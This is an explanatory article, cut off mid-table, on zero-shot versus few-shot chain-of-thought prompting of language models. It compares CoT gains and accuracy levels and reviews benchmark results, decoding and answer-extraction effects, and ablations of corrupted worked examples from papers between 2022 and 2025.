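# Zero-shot and few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, and the reasoning boundary

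## Zero-shot and few-shot chain-of-thought, and two ways to compare them

A large language model continues a passage of text, called the prompt. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), adds one token, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Chain-of-thought prompting means wording the prompt so that the model writes out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought (CoT), before it states a final answer. The method requires no retraining. Sprague, Yin and colleagues described it as the default way to get a language model to reason in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), two years after it was introduced.

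Researchers usually get a model to produce a chain of thought in one of two ways. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight problems with step-by-step solutions before the question, and very large models then answered in steps too. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used no solved problems, only the instruction "Let's think step by step", and models of the same generation still produced steps. A solved problem in the prompt is a worked example (papers also say exemplar, demonstration or "shot"), so a prompt with worked examples is few-shot and a prompt without them is zero-shot. In 2022, worked examples gave clearly better results, but by 2025 and 2026 the instruction alone often did as well or better on mathematics. The question of whether chain of thought "helps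 zero-shot more" can be read in two ways, which can give opposite answers.

### One problem, five prompts

Here is a problem adapted from Wei and colleagues. A cafeteria has 23 apples. The cooks use 20 for lunch and then buy 6 more. How many apples are there now? Only the text around this question changes between the rows below.

| Prompt type | Text before the question | Text after the question | What the model should write |
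|---|---|---|---|
| Direct zero-shot | none | The answer (arabic numerals) is | a number |
| Direct few-shot | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? The answer is 11. | none | "The answer is" and a number |
| Free-form zero-shot | none | none | anything |
| Zero-shot CoT | none | Let's think step by step. | steps, then a number |
| Few-shot CoT | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? He starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. | none, or an instruction to reason | steps, then "The answer is" and a number |

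Direct answering means asking for the answer with no written steps. The direct zero-shot prompt, which follows Kojima and colleagues, ends where a number belongs, so the most likely continuation is a number. This suits models that simply continue a passage. Several commercial chat models do not let the user begin the reply, so Sprague and colleagues told these models to answer immediately, then checked how early in the output the answer appeared, in case the model had written steps first.

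The two few-shot prompts differ only in whether the example shows reasoning steps between its question and its answer. Wei and colleagues call the version without steps standard prompting. In the illustration that opens their paper, a model incorrectly answers the cafeteria question with 27 after an example without steps, and correctly answers 9 after an example with them. A model produces text from left to right, so the steps can affect the answer only if they come before it. Wei and colleagues preferred the name "chain of thought" to "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after the answer.

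Zero-shot CoT took two runs of the model in the original experiments. Kojima and colleagues let the model continue from "Let's think step by step". They then added its output to the prompt, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and ran the model again to get a number. Few-shot CoT needs one run because the worked examples all end with the same phrase, which the model tends to copy.

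The remaining prompt, free-form, is the problem alone. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) includes it as a baseline beside zero-shot CoT and few-shot CoT. Recent models often use chain of thought even with this prompt. Sprague and colleagues point out that systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 (Meta's open model family) write steps by default when they get a reasoning problem. For such a model, subtracting free-form accuracy from zero-shot CoT accuracy measures what the instruction adds but very little of what the steps add, because the model writes steps under both prompts.

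Papers use these names inconsistently. Kojima and colleagues use "zero-shot" alone to mean direct answering. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean zero-shot CoT, because all its prompts, with or without worked examples, include an instruction to reason step by step. The two studies also vary different things. Cheng and colleagues add or remove worked examples and keep the instruction fixed, whereas Kojima and colleagues' main comparison is between prompts with the instruction and prompts that ask for the answer directly, both without worked examples. Comparing the "zero-shot" results of the two papers would therefore mean comparing a model that answers directly with one that writes out its reasoning.

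### Gains and levels

Write *A* for accuracy, the percentage of test problems that a model gets right. A subscript 0 stands for zero-shot and *k* for few-shot with *k* worked examples. The CoT gain is accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy with direct answering, in the same setting:

$$G_0 = A_0^{\text{CoT}} - A_0^{\text{direct}}, \qquad G_k = A_k^{\text{CoT}} - A_k^{\text{direct}}$$

One reading of "does it help zero-shot more?" compares the gains, and asks whether $G_0 - G_k$ is positive. The other compares levels, and asks whether zero-shot CoT simply scores higher than few-shot CoT:

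$$L = A_0^{\text{CoT}} - A_k^{\text{CoT}}$$

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show that the two readings can disagree in either direction.

| Invented case (% correct) | Zero-shot direct | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot direct | Few-shot CoT | Zero-shot gain | Few-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 70 | 40 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Model B | 30 | 85 | 20 | 80 | 55 | 60 |

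With model A, chain of thought adds more in the zero-shot setting (50 points against 40), but few-shot CoT has the higher score. With model B it is the other way round. The reason is plain once the definitions are rearranged:

$$G_0 - G_k = L + \left(A_k^{\text{direct}} - A_0^{\text{direct}}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the change in direct-answering accuracy when worked examples are added. Model A's examples raise its direct accuracy by 20 points and its CoT accuracy by only 10, so its gain from CoT is 10 points smaller with examples than without, even though its CoT accuracy is higher. If worked examples didn't change direct accuracy, comparing gains would always give the same result as comparing CoT accuracy.

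This also happens with real models. Kojima and colleagues tested a GPT-3 model on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. CoT raised its accuracy by 61.0 points zero-shot and 59.2 points with eight worked examples, although few-shot CoT scored higher, at 93.0% compared with 78.7% for zero-shot CoT.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a prompt for a given job needs the level and can ignore the direct-answering columns. Someone who wants to know what the written steps contribute needs the gain, but the gain can't exceed the share of problems the model gets wrong when answering directly. A model that already gets 90% of problems right by answering directly can gain at most 10 points.

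Published gains do not always compare chain-of-thought (CoT) and direct prompts in the same setting. In their literature survey, Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, and where a paper tried several prompts, they took the best CoT prompt and the best direct prompt, whether zero-shot or few-shot. This is a fair way to test whether CoT helps at all, but it cannot separate zero-shot gains from few-shot gains, because one accuracy may be zero-shot and the other few-shot. Their own experiments, on 20 datasets and 14 models, do run the settings separately.

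### GSM8K and MATH

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of mathematics problems, both from 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, with 1,319 kept for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. The hard part is reading the story correctly and keeping track of the quantities. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them.

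The MATH dataset is harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions and set aside 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. For a rough human comparison, the team gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. A student who did not like mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

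Both papers tested written steps before the technique had a name, and they got opposite results. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a model of 6 billion parameters on GSM8K's own solutions. It solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out the solution first and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone. Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse on MATH with steps than without. Those models solved only 3.0% to 6.9% of the problems, so most of the steps were presumably wrong and didn't help the models reach the right answer. These scores don't show how well models of 2026 perform. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family gets 88.6% on GSM8K when the prompt contains only the problem.

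*Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "reasoning boundary" for a limit on reasoning difficulty. Beyond some number of steps, or some size of calculation, a model's accuracy would collapse even when it writes out its working. On problems far past this limit, every prompt fails, so the differences in gain and in level both shrink towards zero. In a table of results, this looks the same as two prompts that work equally well.

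### Decoding and answer extraction

A figure such as 88.6% depends on two technical choices as well as on the model's probabilities. The first is decoding, the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the output is the same every time on the same hardware. This is why most of the studies above use it and report a single run. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 (in effect greedy) when a model had one guess at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred, because greedy decoding would have produced the same guess each time.

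Sampling also allows self-consistency, which means drawing several chains of thought for a problem and taking the most common answer. Kojima and colleagues report that it raised the accuracy of zero-shot CoT on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1% for PaLM 540B, a Google model. Greedy few-shot CoT scored 56.9% with the same model, so using self-consistency only for zero-shot CoT would have reversed the 2022 finding that worked examples improve accuracy.

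Greedy decoding makes a result repeatable, but not necessarily precise. Cheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on GSM8K with no worked examples and with eight. It failed 91 problems under both prompts, 92 only without the examples, and 91 only with them. The two scores differ by a single problem, but the outcome changed on 183 of the 1,319. If a coin toss had settled each of those 183, the gap between two equally good prompts would typically be 13 or 14 problems (the square root of 183), or about one percentage point. A gap of two points on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence on its own. Comparing gains involves four accuracies instead of two, and the noise is usually worse.

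Answer extraction is how a scoring script finds the final answer in the model's text. Kojima and colleagues took the first number in the model's reply to their closing cue, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. For few-shot prompts, they took the text after the words "The answer is". MATH solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box, so the script reads the contents of the box and accepts harmless variations, such as 0.5 for 1/2 or a missing unit.

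These rules can decide a result. Kojima and colleagues scored the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA with two versions of the closing cue. When the cue included "Yes or No", direct zero-shot answering got 12.7% and zero-shot CoT got 54.8%, a gain of 42 points. When the cue was just "The answer is", direct answering got 54.3% and zero-shot CoT got 52.3%, a loss of 2 points. Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects replies in which the script found no usable yes or no, and the 42-point gain is mostly an artefact of scoring.

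Worked examples complicate this further because they show the model how to format a final answer as well as how to reach one. A few-shot prompt can then beat a zero-shot prompt just because the scoring script finds its answers more easily. Sprague and colleagues adjusted their extraction rule for each dataset and model to keep unreadable answers rare. Cheng and colleagues describe a cruder, widely used script that takes the last number in the text as the answer. It marked a GSM8K reply wrong because the last number was 12, although the reply had the correct answer, 6, in a box.

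## 2022: worked examples beat a bare instruction

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues wrote step-by-step solutions to eight arithmetic word problems and put the same eight before every mathematics question they tested, except those from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. They did not tune the wording of these solutions. For AQuA, they used four solved problems from its training set. For comparison, they also gave the models the same example problems with only the final answers.

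Wei and colleagues tested five families of models: GPT-3 and Codex (a model for computer code) from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. The models ranged from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model and a rough measure of its size. Besides mathematics, the tasks covered commonsense questions and two puzzles: joining the last letters of the words in a name, and working out whether a coin is still heads up after several people each either flip it or leave it alone. They reported only few-shot results.

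On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Parameters | Few-shot direct (%) | Few-shot CoT (%) | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
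| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

The previous best score was 55%. Cobbe and colleagues had reached it by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model on the dataset and pairing it with a verifier, a second model that ranks candidate solutions. PaLM and Codex beat that score with eight examples in the prompt and no further training.

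Wei and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps only at around 100 billion parameters. But in their own results the threshold was lower for PaLM, which tripled its score at 62 billion, while LaMDA gained much less at more than twice that size. Size was probably not the only cause, and they acknowledge that larger models usually get more training too. The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Many also repeated themselves or never reached an answer that a script could read, so some of their loss came from failed answer extraction.

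Chain of thought also did little for easy problems. On word problems that need a single operation, text-davinci-002 scored 90.9% when it answered directly and 88.8% when it wrote out steps. On MultiArith, where every problem needs several operations, writing out steps raised its score from 33.8% to 91.7%.

### Which property of the steps mattered

Written steps could help for several reasons, and Wei and colleagues tested three of them with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see whether the effect survives. They rewrote the eight examples so that the model would produce something other than ordinary reasoning. These are the results for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of mostly shorter problems that includes MultiArith:

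| What the examples show | GSM8K (%) | MAWPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |

The equation test checks whether the steps help only because the model writes down the right equation before it answers. On GSM8K the equation alone did not help, so this does not explain the gain there. On MAWPS it gave about half of the full gain, presumably because a short problem translates easily into one equation. One GSM8K problem concerns a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. When LaMDA wrote only an equation, it multiplied the 20 minutes by 0.25, added 4 and gave the answer 6. The expression actually equals 9, which is the correct answer by coincidence. With steps in words,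 LaMDA worked out 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

The dots test shows that a longer output is not enough. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a row of dots gives it extra computation without content, and accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering. Another variant put the reasoning after the answer to test whether the examples help only by prompting the model to use relevant knowledge. This did not help either, so the model needed to write the steps before giving its answer. With ordinary reasoning, LaMDA solved only 14.3% of the GSM8K problems in this test, so the three failed variants are hard to tell apart, but all of them scored far lower.

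The choice of examples mattered too, though less than the presence of steps. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% on GSM8K with one set and 17.6% with the other. Accuracy on the coin puzzle varied much more, from 99.6% with the original examples to 71.4% with a colleague's. In a preliminary experiment on reversing a list of five items, two researchers could not write examples that worked, but a third wrote some that led the model to solve the task perfectly.

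### The instruction alone

In May 2022, Kojima and colleagues tested whether the examples were necessary. They used the two runs described above, one to elicit the reasoning after "Let's think step by step" and another to extract the answer. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. On MultiArith, the instruction raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, the model went from 10.4% to 40.7%.

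They also ran Wei and colleagues' examples on the same model, which makes both of the comparisons defined earlier possible:

| Prompt (text-davinci-002) | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct zero-shot | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Direct few-shot, 8 examples | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Few-shot CoT, 2 examples | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Few-shot CoT, 8 examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| Few-shot CoT, 8 examples, plus the instruction | 92.8 | 51.5 |

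For MultiArith, the table yields the gains quoted earlier, 61.0 points zero-shot and 59.2 with eight examples, and a difference in level of $L = 78.7 - 93.0 = -14.3$. For GSM8K, the zero-shot gain, the few-shot gain and the difference in level are

$$G_0 = 40.7 - 10.4 = 30.3, \qquad G_8 = 48.7 - 15.6 = 33.1, \qquad L = 40.7 - 48.7 = -8.0$$

With worked examples, the model solved about 86 more of MultiArith's 600 problems and 105 more of GSM8K's 1,319 than with the bare instruction. Both gaps are well beyond the noise of a single run. On GSM8K, however, two examples beat the instruction by only 0.6 points, or eight problems, so the larger gap required more than two.

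It is less clear which setting gained more from chain of thought. On MultiArith, it added 1.8 points more in the zero-shot setting than in the few-shot setting, while on GSM8K it added 2.8 points more in the few-shot setting. The MultiArith result depends on the cue that extracts the answer. Kojima and colleagues repeated the zero-shot runs with the plain cue "The answer is", which is also how the worked examples end. Direct answering then scored 22.7% and zero-shot CoT 79.3%, a gain of 56.6 points, compared with 59.2 in the few-shot setting. With PaLM 540B on GSM8K, the gain was 30.5 points zero-shot and 39.0 few-shot. The 2022 figures give no good reason to think that chain of thought helped more without examples.

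The instruction had one advantage over worked examples in that it worked unchanged across tasks. When Kojima and colleagues put worked examples from a commonsense quiz in front of MultiArith problems, the model solved only 27.0% of them. But the instruction also led to errors of its own. The model sometimes reached the correct answer, then kept going and changed it to a wrong one, and sometimes it just restated the question. Examples show a model where to stop, which may partly explain why they did better.

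### How much the wording mattered

Kojima and colleagues tried nine encouraging instructions on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" scored highest. The single word "First," came close at 77.3%. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, 21 points below the full phrase, and the weakest of the nine, "The answer is after the proof.", scored 45.7%. Irrelevant or misleading phrases such as "Abrakadabra!" and "Don't think. Just feel." scored 19% or below, about the same as direct answering. The best and worst encouraging instructions differed by 33 points, more than twice the gap between the best one and eight worked examples. A researcher who tried only a weak wording would therefore have reported a much larger advantage for examples.

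If wording matters this much, a computer search might find a better instruction. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a search, called Automatic Prompt Engineer. The researchers collected reasoning that text-davinci-002 had produced after "Let's think step by step" and discarded every case with a wrong answer. A language model then proposed new instructions beginning with "Let's", and the search kept the one that made the remaining reasoning most probable. The selected instruction began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and gave the reason for doing so, which was to make certain of the answer.

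With this instruction, text-davinci-002 scored 82.0% on MultiArith, up from 78.7%, and 43.0% on GSM8K, up from 40.7%. These are gains of about 20 and 30 problems. Zhou and colleagues collected the reasoning from Kojima and colleagues' benchmarks, so the search may have seen some of the questions they later used for scoring. The new wording improved scores on six of those 12 benchmarks. It still scored below eight worked examples, by 11.0 points on MultiArith and 5.7 on GSM8K.

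Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, later found that no wording was best everywhere. They tested ten zero-shot prompts on six models between February and April 2023, using 198 multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and medicine. They scored the answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for guessing, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement with the answer key. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the automatically found wording, 0.80 with "Let's think step by step" and 0.71 with the question alone. The automatically found wording also scored higher than "Let's think step by step" on text-davinci-002, the model it was originally found for (0.53 to 0.42), but lower on GPT-3.5-turbo (0.62 to 0.66).

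With so few questions, most of these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4's two best prompts, 0.77 to 0.90 and 0.73 to 0.87, largely overlap. Averaged over the six models, the nine reasoning prompts scored between 0.47 and 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the question alone. Hebenstreit et al. call the question alone "direct" prompting, but it allowed free-form answers, so GPT-4 may already have reasoned in writing.

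### Letting the model write its own examples

Prompting with worked examples performed better than the bare instruction in 2022, but somebody had to write the solutions, and different tasks needed different ones. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Auto-CoT, which removes that work. Auto-CoT prompts the model with "Let's think step by step" to answer a few questions, then uses those answers as the worked examples for the rest.

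But some of those answers are wrong. At first Zhang and colleagues chose, for each test question, the eight most similar questions in the dataset. This did worse on MultiArith than choosing eight at random (82.8% against 86.2%). The model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, and it then copied that mistake from the examples. In one case the test question was how long a chef needs to cook the rest of his potatoes. The solutions in the similar examples all gave the time for the whole batch, and the model did the same. With random examples it answered correctly.

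Auto-CoT therefore spreads its choices out. A separate program turns each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the questions into as many groups as there will be examples, usually eight. The method takes from each group the question nearest the centre that has at most 60 tokens and that the model answers in at most five steps, because short questions with short solutions are less likely to contain errors. The finished prompt contains these examples, the test question and the instruction to think step by step. The method never needs a correct answer from a person.

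With text-davinci-002, Auto-CoT equalled or beat hand-written examples on all ten datasets in Zhang and colleagues' tests. It scored 92.0% against 91.7% on MultiArith and 47.9% against 46.9% on GSM8K. Eight of the ten margins were one point or less, and the comparison figures came from earlier papers, so it is safer to call the two methods equal. With Codex, hand-written examples scored higher on MultiArith (96.8% to 93.2%) but lower on GSM8K (59.4% to 62.8%).

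Auto-CoT scored 13.3 points higher than the instruction alone on MultiArith and 7.2 points higher on GSM8K, although the model itself had written all the reasoning in its examples in response to that same instruction. The advantage of worked examples therefore can't have depended on mathematical knowledge that a person put into them. On MultiArith, accuracy barely fell even when half of the examples had wrong answers. Later experiments studied the effect of errors further by corrupting examples on purpose.

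### The models of 2022

These results come from a particular generation of models. Google had trained LaMDA and PaLM mainly to continue text, so whether they reasoned in steps depended on how the prompt was written. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions in general. It had not published the full details of the training data, but Kojima and colleagues concluded from what was available that the model had not been specially prepared for multi-step reasoning.

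A worked example got models like these to write out steps. It also set the length and style of the steps, showed where to stop, and fixed the format of the final answer. Developers can train a model to do all of this without examples, and later chat models already write steps when given a bare problem. Eight worked examples can add much less to such models, and on mathematics some newer models now do better with a bare instruction than with worked examples.

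## 2022 to 2024: what the examples teach and which tasks gain

Auto-CoT showed that worked examples can help even when many of their answers are wrong, so they must supply something besides correct solutions. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tried to find out what, most of them by deliberately corrupting the examples and measuring how much accuracy the models lost. Others studied which kinds of task gain from chain of thought.

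### Wrong labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported an early test of this kind, using prompts without reasoning steps. Min, Lyu and colleagues gave models a few solved classification and multiple-choice questions, then replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that an enthusiastic film review might carry the label "negative". Accuracy dropped only slightly. The set of possible labels, the kind of text in the examples and the overall format mattered much more than whether the labels were correct. When a model had no other way to know the labels, even replacing them with random English words worked significantly better than leaving them out.

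This suggests that the model already knows how to do the task, and that the examples show it what the task looks like. But a label is one choice from a short list, so the result doesn't show whether a model can also ignore errors in a chain of steps. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) cites later studies in which the importance of correct labels varied with the task, and in which larger models learned an unfamiliar pairing of inputs and labels from the examples.

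### Wrong steps

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to chain of thought. They rewrote the steps in all eight of Wei and colleagues' arithmetic examples so that they no longer led to the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The original steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid steps are 42 − 32 = 10, which is how many more chocolates the sister has than Leah, then 10 + 35 = 45, and finally 45 − 6 = 39, where the 6 is unexplained. Seven of the eight rewritten examples still end with the correct answer.

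They also tried other kinds of damage. They shuffled the order of the numbers or the wording, or replaced them with numbers and wording from an unrelated problem. Their main model was text-davinci-002, and they used 800 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems:

| Steps in the eight examples | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (direct answering) | 15.4 |
| Intact | 48.5 |
| Invalid logic | 39.5 |
| Numbers in the wrong order | 35.8 |
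| Wording from an unrelated problem | 32.8 |
| Random numbers | 27.5 |
| Wording in the wrong order | 25.8 |
| Numbers and wording both in the wrong order | 23.1 |
| Numbers and wording both unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the invalid examples kept more than 80% of the accuracy of the intact ones. But direct answering already gets 15.4%, and the invalid examples kept 73% of the CoT gain over that baseline. Wang and colleagues also doubt that the two prompts differ systematically, but their own counts show that they do. Of the 196 problems (out of 800) on which the outcomes differed, the model solved 134 only with the intact examples and 62 only with the invalid ones. That is a gap of 72, whereas chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 14. Valid logic in the examples therefore helped this model and accounted for roughly a quarter of the gain.

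When the model got the right answer, it almost always used sound steps, although none of its examples contained any. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason about such problems in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that the examples mainly showed it what form the output should take. They point out that this is also a failure to learn, because if the task had been to write invalid steps, the model would not have learned it from the examples.

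The model did copy examples that were off topic. When both the numbers and the wording in the examples came from elsewhere, 15 of the 20 solutions inspected were about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or bus passengers, and accuracy fell below that of direct answering.

The effect of the damage depended on the model:

| Model | Direct (%) | Intact steps (%) | Invalid steps (%) | Share of CoT gain kept | Unrelated steps (%) |
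|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 76% | 16.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 73% | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 92% | 16.2 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 101% | 64.5 |

Google had fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on arithmetic and factual questions with written steps, and no kind of damage to the examples in its prompt significantly changed its accuracy on GSM8K. The examples still raised accuracy by 42 points over direct answering, but apparently only because they prompted the model to write steps. Researchers later ran similar tests on newer models by adding noise to the examples.

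*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar result on other tasks, the difficult and varied problems of BIG-Bench Hard, many of which involve algorithms or logic. Valid chain of thought scored best on average, logically invalid chain of thought came close behind, and both beat examples with only answers.

### Numbers, equations and words

If valid logic matters fairly little, other parts of the steps must matter more. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divided each example into symbols (such as the numbers), patterns (such as the equations) and the remaining text, then changed one part at a time. They used PaLM 62B for their main results and report that GPT-3 and Codex behaved similarly. On GSM8K, PaLM 62B scored as follows:

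| Steps in the examples | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (direct answering) | 10.1 |
| Intact | 27.4 |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7 |
| Decimals in place of whole numbers | 28.2 |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
| Words in an unusual order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2 |
| Words without the equation | 21.5 |
| Different people and objects from those in the question | 16.6 |
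| Equation without words | 10.0 |

Changing the numbers in the examples or getting the sums wrong lowered accuracy only slightly. Removing the words removed the whole gain, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' equation-only test on LaMDA. One test question shows why. It asks how many legs there are in total in a pet shop with 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. Given equation-only examples, PaLM added 5 + 2 + 10 and answered 17. Given full examples, writing in sentences led it to state that dogs and cats have four legs each and birds two, which the question leaves out, and it reached 48.

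Wrong examples did serious harm, however, when the model had to judge whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line". The steps in the example are that Murray is a basketball player and that being perfect from the line is part of basketball. These steps raised accuracy from 71.1% to 93.7%. With the wrong sport in the examples, accuracy fell to 46.0%, worse than guessing. An arithmetic example with a wrong sum still shows the general approach, but here the whole rule is that the two sports must match, so changing one may have led the model to the wrong rule.

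Correct examples can also mislead. In a sorting task, the model scored 60.6% when the examples used the digits 1 to 9, as they did originally, and 80.0% when they used larger numbers, such as 11, 23 and 34. An ordered list of the digits 1 to 9 also looks like counting, and Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the larger numbers made it clearer that the task was sorting.

### Planning problems

These experiments mostly used tasks that had probably appeared many times in the models' training data. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether examples can teach a model a procedure. They objected to test sets such as GSM8K because the problems cannot easily be made larger and copies on the web may have ended up in the training data. They instead used Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a program has to rearrange blocks into given stacks.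 A computer can generate new Blocksworld problems of any size and check each plan move by move.

Their simplest problems start with every block on the table and ask for one stack in a given order. The solver only has to find the bottom block and then add the others one by one. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems had from 3 to 20. The researchers wrote several kinds of prompt, from general to narrow. The results for 261 of these simple problems were:

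| Prompt | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4-Turbo (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Examples from any Blocksworld problem, plans only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Examples that check each move against the rules of planning | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Examples of a method for all Blocksworld problems | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |

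The method in the last row is to take every stack apart, put all the blocks on the table and build the required stacks from there. GPT-4 reached 59.3% with an even narrower prompt, whose examples were of exactly the same type as the test problems.

The instruction alone added three correct answers out of 261 for GPT-4, five for GPT-4-Turbo and one for Claude 3 Opus. Reasoning steps in the examples added 21 to 45 points when they showed a suitable method. Chain of thought helped far more with examples than without, unlike on the arithmetic problems of 2022.

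Stechly and colleagues argue that only the narrowest prompt came near the best result, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's 51.3% for the general method, since that score kept most of the improvement. But the test in this table needs only half of the general method, because no stack has to be taken apart. On the full range of problems for which they designed the general prompt, they found no meaningful improvement. Accuracy also fell drastically with every prompt as the stacks grew, although a taller stack only requires more of the same moves. A conventional planning program solves all of these problems. Self-consistency made the results worse. GPT-4-Turbo similarly failed to generalise to larger versions of the coin puzzle, the last-letter puzzle and multi-step arithmetic.

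Models can also copy the style of worked examples and still get the answer wrong. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that major models often did this when given examples of step-by-step planning. One reason it gives is that chain of thought tends to follow a single line of moves, whereas planning often requires trying several and going back. The other is that, in problems about moving blocks, the models lost track of where the blocks were as the plan went on.

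The two groups of experiments can be reconciled by what the models already knew. Invalid steps did little damage on GSM8K because the models could already do school arithmetic and needed only a cue to write it out. They had no reliable method for Blocksworld, so the content of the examples mattered a great deal, and what they learned did not extend far beyond the cases in the prompt. Wang and colleagues had already written that success on familiar tasks could not establish that models learn to reason from a few examples, and had called for tests on tasks where models have less prior knowledge.

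### Which tasks gain

Sprague and colleagues studied which tasks benefit from chain of thought. For their review of published results, they searched for the term in all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. Of the 516 papers that mentioned it, 110 compared chain of thought with direct answering. The team sorted the 264 datasets in those 110 papers into 14 categories.

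Chain of thought clearly improved accuracy in three categories: symbolic and algorithmic tasks (by 14.2 points on average), mathematics (12.3) and logical reasoning (6.9). Across all other categories, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without, a difference that Sprague and colleagues do not count in its favour. Chain of thought also uses more computation, so a fairer comparison would give direct answering the same amount, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

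Several apparent exceptions in the literature turned out to be symbolic problems classified as something else. One spatial navigation task, for instance, mostly requires counting steps.

The team's own zero-shot experiments showed the same pattern. Their 14 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the 20 datasets fell into five groups:

| Type of task | Direct (%) | Zero-shot CoT (%) | CoT gain |
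|---|---|---|---|
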